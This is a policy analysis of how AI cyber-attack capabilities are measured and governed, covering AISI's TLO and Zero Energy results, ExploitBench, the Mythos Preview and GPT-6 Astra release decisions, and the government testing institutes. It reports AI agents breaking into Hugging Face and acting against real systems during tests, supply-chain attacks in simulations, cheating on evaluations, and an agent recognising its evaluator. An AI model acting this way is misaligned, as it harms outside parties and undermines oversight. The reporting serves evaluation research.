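In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. By May the figure was six of ten, for a newer checkpoint of the model that AISI had since received, as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic had given this newer checkpoint to its partners in April, so AISI's first result probably understated the capabilities of the model those partners were using.

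| Model | Released | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, on a smaller token budget | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | Not released | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | April 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
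| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the source |

The gap between three and six successes could easily be due to chance, since two equally able models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Anterola and colleagues, who compiled most of the figures in the table, pair the newer checkpoint's six completions with an average of 22 steps, but AISI reported that average for the earlier checkpoint. If it also applied to the newer one, the four failed attempts would have averaged only about seven steps, far fewer than Opus 4.6 managed. The newer checkpoint's true average was therefore probably higher than 22.

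The record for GPT-5.5 is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports one complete attack in ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues report two, although they cite the card, and AISI reported three in May without explaining the change. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a model with a 20% success rate would succeed one, two or three times in ten attempts about 77% of the time.

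The scores of zero for older models are also weaker evidence than they look. AISI ran only five attempts each by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex up to the full budget of 100 million tokens, and five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 52%. The rise in average steps is better evidence that the newer models were more capable.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic released their models

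OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and released it to the public with expanded safeguards. TLO results can't explain the classification, because OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as High even though neither had completed the attack. OpenAI still had to determine whether GPT-5.5 had reached Critical.

OpenAI set GPT-5.5 to work for days at a time on widely used, hardened software. It reported that the model found promising flaws but never turned one into a complete working attack on a product in its standard configuration. The main obstacle was judgement, such as deciding which flaws deserved more work. GPT-5.5 also succeeded at least once on 14 of OpenAI's own 15 simulated networks, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI did not take this as a sign of Critical capability, because the model had done much worse at finding and exploiting new flaws.

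Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public. It offered the model, for defensive work only, to organisations that maintain important software through its Project Glasswing programme. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's cyber capabilities, including its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help. Anthropic added in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of the RSP, which has no threshold for cyberattack.

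Both companies therefore gave most weight to their own tests on real software. TLO alone would have given them little reason to treat the two models differently. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the published TLO results were one success in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and three in ten for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What the shared score changed

The TLO results were more useful to outsiders than to the two developers. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that GPT-5.5's public release had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

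Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, including TLO, into one index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

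Epoch AI found less support for the claimed leap in finding flaws, because it knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for that skill. In May, 21 organisations using Mythos Preview reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, so the partners may have found more flaws partly because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic therefore based part of its case for restricting the model on evidence that could not be checked with a shared test.

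### Would a common floor have helped?

Anterola and colleagues argue that incompatible thresholds put pressure on careful developers to match less careful ones, and that a common minimum would reduce this pressure. The minimum they propose is a complete attack on TLO. Both models would have reached it in spring 2026, whichever figure is right for GPT-5.5, and both developers would then have had to strengthen their safeguards at about the same time.

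The floor would probably have changed little in practice that spring, because OpenAI had applied its High safeguards since February, two months before any model was known to have completed TLO. Anterola and colleagues support their choice of floor by suggesting that OpenAI independently identified a meaningful threshold at the first completions. The February classification of GPT-5.3-Codex, which had not completed TLO, counts against that.

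The floor also does not specify which safeguards a developer must add. Anterola and colleagues intend it to trigger closer scrutiny rather than to govern release. OpenAI could still have sold access to the public while Anthropic limited its model to selected partners, and both could have claimed to comply. A rule meant to make developers act alike would also have to specify which forms of access are allowed above the floor.

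A floor would have made Anthropic's decision more binding. The company restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, so it could have lifted the restriction without breaching its RSP. A floor would have had a larger effect on a developer with a similar model and no plans to add safeguards, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in that position.

### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

On the night of 6 August, less than five months after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI decided it could not rule out the Critical level for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. It announced the decision, its first Critical classification, the next day.

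OpenAI had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, for another reason. Agents built on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The pause lasted two weeks while OpenAI secured the computers used for the training. OpenAI held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

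OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and released it two days later. Its framework permits the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI published the full system card only on the day of release, so outsiders could not challenge the detailed evidence beforehand.

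### The evidence for the Critical classification

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and earns credit for up to 16 stages of progress towards a working attack. The model gets full marks for a flaw if it runs its own code on the target in any of five attempts. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested.

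One task shows why OpenAI worried about contamination. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different flaw that was already public. This still earns full marks under ExploitBench's rules. ExploitGym is stricter because an AI judge checks whether the model used the intended flaw. ExploitBench scores also depend on who calculates them, since OpenAI combines a model's five attempts while Epoch AI averages over attempts.

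OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack, which gave OpenAI direct evidence of a skill that ExploitBench doesn't measure.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, provided outside evidence. In its FrontierCyber test, a model must achieve a goal, such as gaining access to a system, on current software or hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

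| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's difficulty ratings are predictions, and they fit the results poorly. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. The failures on the Elite challenges are therefore hard to interpret. Seven failures are also too few to show a firm limit, since a model with a 40% success rate could still fail all seven.

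Irregular found that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, its test of long, multi-stage attacks, rose from 27% to 59%. Other companies' models have also been tested on versions of CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI lists Claude Mythos 5 at 36.7% and Mythos Preview at 29.2%, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that developers' figures were comparable. The set of scenarios may have changed since, as GPT-5.5 was tested on 11 and Astra on ten.

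Astra barely improved on Sol at evasion, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. A model that can break into systems but is often detected would be much less dangerous to an organisation with an active security team.

The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own experts, who asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

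Irregular, in contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The difference may come from the targets or from how each tester drew out the model's abilities. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subagents (helpers that work on parts of a task), while Irregular tested without access to the public internet. Still, the Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, so on this point the classification depends on tests OpenAI designed and ran itself.

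One version of the threshold also requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only two in detail. Success against two very different, well-defended kinds of software is good evidence that Astra could break into others, but it isn't proof. OpenAI had good reason to act without more examples, since underestimating such a model would do much more harm than putting unnecessary safeguards on it.

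### Which tests others could repeat

ExploitBench is public, and governments have used it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from NIST, the American standards agency, gives ExploitBench results with 95% confidence intervals for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and several others. However, an outside tester would need a version of Astra with fewer cyber safeguards to reproduce OpenAI's result, because the default version refuses much of the work.

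| Evidence on Astra | Could others repeat it? |
|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Yes, with suitable access to the model |
| OpenAI's test with 20 newer flaws | Partly: others could collect recent flaws, but OpenAI chose this set and ran the test internally |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular could run it on other developers' models, but outsiders would depend on its account |
| Attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | No: OpenAI withholds product names, configurations and details of the attacks |

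OpenAI has a good reason for secrecy about the last of these, because some users may not yet have installed the fixes. But the secrecy makes the evidence that bears most directly on the threshold the hardest to reproduce.

### Safeguards inside and outside OpenAI

OpenAI had to plan for people misusing Astra and for Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for, so it needed safeguards within the company as well as for customers.

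OpenAI staff encrypted saved copies of Astra and restricted access to them. They also isolated test environments and limited the model's use of networks and tools. Monitoring software checks Astra's actions and written reasoning whenever it uses tools, and can alert people who can stop the work. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI staff could use it, and OpenAI limited that use at first.

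For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In one test, it refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters are meant to catch requests that get past the model, and OpenAI places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. OpenAI planned to extend access for advanced security work from the first small group of testers to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

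Customers also get a version of the internal monitoring. In ChatGPT, if it detects what looks like an unauthorised action, it can pause the task until the user reviews it. For developers using OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI expected these checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security.

OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions with simulations based on the Hugging Face incident. The simulations gave a model very hard tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident, so it is better evidence about that kind of failure than about new ones. A capability benchmark wouldn't have shown the difference between the models, because it measures whether a model can break into a system, not whether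 it will try to without permission.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and a harder network

AISI had to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during a test, an incident it reported in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, announced that most testing could resume. The pause covered at least part of the time when OpenAI was deciding about Astra, when an independent test against stronger defences would have been most useful.

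AISI published results from such a test on 1 December. Its new network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than TLO and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.

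The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. It also notes that the simulation had no security team watching and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

Twelve successes in 12 runs make a true success rate below about 74% unlikely under the same conditions. But Zero Energy can't show how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra, because both had perfect records. It adds to OpenAI's case by providing independent evidence of the gap between Sol and the Astra models. That evidence became public almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

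### Why the Critical decision needed more than a benchmark

ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw. One version of the Critical threshold requires the model to find unknown flaws, and the other requires it to devise a new attack on a hardened target. ExploitBench tests neither ability, so even a score of 100% with no contamination would not have shown that the model had either. Success against hardened software also distinguished Astra from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had kept at High.

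A fixed benchmark of unknown flaws would also be hard to maintain. When a model finds such a flaw, the tester should report it so the software's makers can fix it, and later models may then learn about it in training. OpenAI's new Sandbox Bench has this problem. All but one of its 22 tasks involve flaws that were unknown when OpenAI built it. Astra solved ten of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. OpenAI is not naming the affected software while it reports the flaws, but the tasks will be less useful for testing future models once the details are public.

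OpenAI could still make the evidence easier to check by publishing the flaws Astra found in the browser and operating system, along with records of the runs, once users have had time to install the fixes. Outside experts could then judge how well defended the targets were and how much help Astra received. They could also test other models on the same unpatched versions, if those models' training data ended before the flaws were published.

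## Testing by the UK and US government institutes

OpenAI's strongest evidence about Astra came from tests that outsiders can't repeat. Government testers can partly make up for this. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States sometimes get models before release, often with the safeguards removed, and they can run the same test on several developers' models. But they depend on the developers' consent, and many of their results stay confidential.

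### Mandates and agreements

AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it told the institute to concentrate on national security and crime rather than on bias or free speech. The institute does research and has no regulatory powers. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that it can't compel a company to share a model, and that giving it this power would take legislation.

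AISI's access therefore depends on agreements with developers. The UK government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with AISI. Google DeepMind expanded its research partnership with the institute in December 2025, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

CAISI, part of NIST, is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

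In September 2026 President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports, and CAISI became CAISSI. Its earlier evaluations appear under the name CAISI.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced at the same time that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing before and after release.

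Neither institute can stop a release. AISI can't require developers to give it access to their models, and CAISI's mandate gives it no power to license models or forbid their release. If either institute found that a model exceeded a developer's threshold, it could tell the developer, tell its own government or publish the result, but the developer would decide what to do.

### From access to publication

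Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the institute a version of the model. CAISI often receives versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov. Refusals interfere much less with tests of these versions.

The institute then chooses its tests, usually a mix of public and private benchmarks, and reports its findings to the developer. CAISI says one purpose of this exchange is "driving voluntary product improvements" (quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). A developer that learns of a weakness early enough can fix it before customers use the model.

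Publishing evaluation results is optional. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but detailed results from only a few are public.

### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research and access. They first jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, published a technical report on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model to customers.

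In their joint test, the US and UK institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of biology, cyberattack, software development and safeguards, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), and in biology they published only the American results. Dividing the work let them test more in a short time, but it meant they rarely checked each other's figures.

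The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 the same way and published the results that December. The US institute used public benchmarks, including Cybench's 40 hacking tasks and biology questions from LAB-Bench. The UK institute used 47 hacking tasks, 15 from public contests and 32 of its own.

On the US institute's tasks, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%. But on the UK institute's tasks at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%.

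The results could differ without either institute having made a mistake. Ten points on a set of 40 tasks is only four tasks, and the two sets covered different skills. The institutes may also have given the models different tools and numbers of attempts. But a reader who had seen only one of the results would have thought o1's ranking was more certain than it was.

### Comparisons across developers

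An institute can produce comparable scores if it gives several developers' models the same tasks under the same conditions. The institutes have done this to varying degrees in their published evaluations.

| Evaluation | Models compared | How far the conditions matched |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | The new model and a few reference models | Each institute had its own tests, so scores from one can't be compared with scores from the other |
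| Mythos Preview on TLO, spring 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI models | Same network; some older models had smaller token budgets or fewer attempts |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Two Chinese developers' models and leading American ones | Same benchmark and token limit on the main tests, but Kimi K3 took fewer tests overall |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Three OpenAI models | Safeguards disabled; no other developer's results yet |
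| AISI's trend reporting | More than 30 models from several developers | One evaluator throughout, but harder tasks and larger budgets over time |

The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 comes closest to a proper comparison between developers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, which gave governments and companies some warning before the weights were due.

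The institutes used two tests that developers had already cited, ExploitBench and TLO. NIST gives these results:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran its own code on the target | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on TLO (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
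| Complete attacks on TLO | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two most reliable |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench entirely through partial progress, such as crashing the program or reading its memory. It did not reach the most serious outcome in any of the 41 tasks. If each task were an independent trial, that result would make a true success rate above about 9% unlikely. Ten failures on TLO would have been much weaker evidence of a low success rate.

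The gap on TLO is also probably real. Two equally able models would produce a split at least as uneven as seven successes to one about 2% of the time. But Kimi K3's single success shows that it can take over a small, weakly defended network unaided once someone has given it a foothold.

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but Kimi K3's safeguards stayed on. This might have made the comparison unfair, but refusals probably didn't lower Kimi K3's scores by much, because its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks.

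The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a scale of overall cyber capability. They used a method inspired by item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the models' successes and failures. A gain of 400 points on the scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. For example, a model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve it about 91% of the time.

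Kimi K3's place on this scale is less certain than the other models'. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and they based its overall score on ExploitBench alone. The American models' scores came from more tasks, covering more kinds of hacking. Kimi K3 might rank higher or lower on a broader set, and the institutes' published margin of error, though wider for Kimi K3, may not fully reflect this uncertainty.

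CAISI has an interest in the outcome of such comparisons because its mandate includes assessing international competition as well as safety. AISI's participation makes the result more credible. The use of a public benchmark also adds credibility, because anyone who can run Kimi K3 can repeat its tests, though repeating the American models' tests would require versions without safeguards.

CAISI has also evaluated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI tested both models and found that they matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to AISI, the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

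No single developer could easily have produced that estimate. It matters for release decisions because restricting a model for its hacking skills gives defenders time, and the lag before an open model catches up suggests how much. Kimi K3's weights were due less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete TLO. Kimi K3 completed it much less reliably, though, so the lag to an equally capable open model would be longer.

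### AISI's trend reporting

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on two years of its own tests. It found that models had improved rapidly at cyber tasks and outperformed specialists with doctorates in some areas of chemistry and biology. Testers could still get past the safeguards of every model they tried, but doing so took about 40 times as long as before, according to MLex.

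A trend measured by one evaluator avoids many of the differences between developers' set-ups, but the evaluator's own methods also improve over time. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing budgets changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. If an institute gives new models 100 million tokens and leaves the old scores at ten million, part of the rise on its chart comes from the larger budget. The institute would have to rerun some older models with the larger budget to separate its effect from improvement in the models.

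Harder tests cause a similar difficulty. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, starting with chatbots and building harder evaluations as models improved. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. With the best model already scoring 73%, the puzzles have limited room to show further progress, so AISI needed longer attacks such as TLO to track it.

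AISI has since built a series of harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy is the hardest so far. Its only published results are for OpenAI's models, although AISI expects to test other companies' models in future. The results show that Astra is a large advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't yet show whether it is ahead of Anthropic's or Google's best model.

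AISI's testing methods also changed between the two Astra releases. In the August incident, a few agents used their internet access to act against real systems. AISI had given agents this access so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have. It responded by tightening access controls and monitoring its tests live. An agent that can't search the web freely may do worse than an earlier one that could, so comparing scores from before and after the change requires knowing what access each model had.

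### Shared software and guidance

AISI has released some of its software to help make testing conditions easier to reproduce. In spring 2024 it made Inspect open source, which lets testers specify the prompts, tools, course of a conversation and grading method. In November 2024 it released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made evaluations, and it later added tools for isolating agents and analysing records of their work.

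Another evaluator can run a test written in Inspect on a different model without changing anything else. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. They want it to become the standard for public bodies, companies and testing firms, which would make it cheaper for new firms to enter the market.

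Testers who share software still choose their own model version, token budget and number of attempts. Sharing software also makes agreement between testers less informative, because if the code grades some answers wrongly, two institutes that run it will get the same wrong score. A second test with separately written software would be better confirmation.

Testers also have to check how a model got its score. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the automatic grader misses cheating, two evaluators running identical code could publish different scores because only one of them reads the transcripts.

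Shared infrastructure may help models recognise that they are being tested. When AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform, the agent identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its recent research activity. If many evaluators adopt the same environment, a model could learn to recognise all of their tests.

NIST's guidance deals more with method than with software. Its January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, sets out practices for automated benchmark evaluations, from choosing the benchmark to reporting the score. A companion document, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results. The choice of statistical model can greatly change the margin of error, as with the narrow and wide margins for GPT-5.5's VCT score.

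NIST is also drafting guidance on uplift, Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift, and will take comments until 22 February 2027. Common practices would help because developers' trials with people have differed in their tasks, comparison groups and grading. Developers are not required to follow any of these documents.

NIST started a testing programme in July 2026 that withholds its data from developers to limit contamination. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, says it grades models on exclusive data in selected areas. The same approach would suit dangerous-capability tests, provided developers trusted NIST with their models and the public trusted NIST's account of the questions.

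### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government institutes founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. They completed their first guidance document when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

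In 2025 the network ran a joint exercise to improve methods for evaluating agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattack. Such an exercise can help institutes agree on how to run a test, which is different from measuring how closely their scores agree.

The institutes' opposite rankings of o1 and the conflicting TLO counts for GPT-5.5 suggest that separate tests of the same model can't be assumed to agree. Several institutes could measure the disagreement by each running the same benchmark on the same model and comparing scores only afterwards. If their scores differed by five points, a three-point difference between two developers' models would mean little.

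### Whether the results change decisions

Developers include some institute findings in their system cards, alongside their own evidence. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives AISI's figures on how often the model mentioned being tested, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes the TLO result. But developers write the cards, which may not reflect the institute's later findings, as the two figures for GPT-5.5 show.

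The institutes' testing has had its clearest effects on safeguards. In 2025 CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-release tests. Developers can repair specific flaws like these, and the institute can check a repair by trying the attack again.

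An institute's capability score adds to the evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold, and the developer weighs that score against its own tests. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release or changed a threshold finding because of an institute's score. Companies could have acted on confidential results without mentioning them, so the public record may understate the institutes' influence. In the best-documented cases, Mythos Preview and Astra, the companies attributed their decisions mainly to their own tests on real software.

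An institute can still usefully check a developer's account of its model. Astra behaved perfectly in OpenAI's simulations of the Hugging Face incident. AISI then ran its own simulations and found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

Both results can be correct, because the simulations offered different opportunities for misconduct. But anyone relying on OpenAI's result alone would have overestimated how broadly Astra's behaviour had improved. AISI published its finding on 28 September, 25 days after the model's release, which was too late to affect most customers' decisions to start using Astra.

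### Access that developers can withdraw

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Two weeks later, the press reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this would be the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

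AISI regained access after 17 days. Developers now release major models within months or even weeks of each other, so an institute could miss a release during even a short interruption. It could test the public version afterwards, but only with the safeguards on. The missing result would also leave a gap in any comparison between developers.

American testing has become less independent of the White House. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help run the center. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News carried an Associated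 Press story that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (*AP sources*, 2026).

Closer ties could help CAISI get models to test and make sure that senior officials act on its findings. They could also give officials more say over which results the center publishes. That would be a particular problem for comparisons of American and Chinese models, because readers need to know that the center would publish a result that embarrassed an American company.

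### Short testing periods and secret results

An institute can run automated benchmarks within days, but a trial in which novices work in a laboratory takes months. Time limits on pre-release testing therefore favour benchmarks, whose results are the easiest to compare but the hardest to relate to real-world danger. An institute with a week may also have to choose between repeating one long attack many times and trying several kinds of attack once or twice each.

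AISI has built a tool, optstop, that continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise or stable. An evaluator needs to fix the stopping rule beforehand, as with the number of attempts.

Confidentiality is harder to fix because the institutes have good reason to withhold biological questions and details of unpatched software flaws. For most tests, they could still publish the number of tasks, token budget, model version and margin of error, as they partly did for Kimi K3.

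The United States has moved further towards secrecy in testing models for cyberattack capabilities. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a classified benchmarking process. Models that reach a classified threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to each one before they give it to their first trusted partners. The administration completed the voluntary framework for this testing in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

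The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, while the government keeps the final decision. The centres' staff already have security clearances and don't depend on developers for money. This review would take extra time and resources, but it could catch a badly designed test before the government relied on it. Developers and the public still couldn't compare a classified score with a published one.

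## What a common measurement does for law and policy

The main policy argument for common measurement is that public scores would let lawmakers compare developers and help outsiders catch misleading claims. A classified score can guide a government's handling of one model, but it doesn't serve either of those uses. If the argument is right, a rising trend in scores should also warn governments early, and developers should be readier to adopt costly safeguards if their rivals face the same trigger.

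Anterola and colleagues want every company to measure its models by the same procedure and accept the same minimum threshold. They think the procedure would allow comparison and auditing straight away. But nobody could enforce the threshold until an oversight body had the power to audit companies and penalise them.

### How far the evidence supports the argument

The best evidence that a common measurement is useful comes from cases where it helped check claims. SecureBio's tests of o1 and o3 gave much lower VCT scores than OpenAI had reported with an easier answer format. Epoch AI found that some sceptics of Claude Mythos Preview had cited results from an earlier checkpoint. Researchers, not regulators, did the checking in both cases.

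Governments have also begun to compare developers. The British and American institutes used TLO and ExploitBench to compare Kimi K3 with other Chinese and American models, and published the results days before Kimi K3 was due to become available for download. This official report uses shared tests in the way the argument describes, but it created no legal duty for any of the companies.

Evidence that scores have influenced legislation is weaker. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with the legislature's reasons for passing it. The legislature says that some developers' reports are not consistent or sufficient, and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". It also refers to advances in AI capabilities described in hearings and in an expert report for the governor. It doesn't cite VCT or any other test, so the text can't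 show whether a particular score influenced the vote.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that preceded SB 53, in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his request for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 followed. AISI's estimate of how quickly open models catch up with closed ones is the kind of trend analysis he asked for. But Newsom made the request before SecureBio had published VCT, so his request is evidence of demand for such measurements, not of their effect.

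The claim about a shared trigger is untested because no such trigger exists, but companies' own statements make it plausible. Google DeepMind's framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". GovAI reports that Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if those safeguards are more effective and cost about the same.

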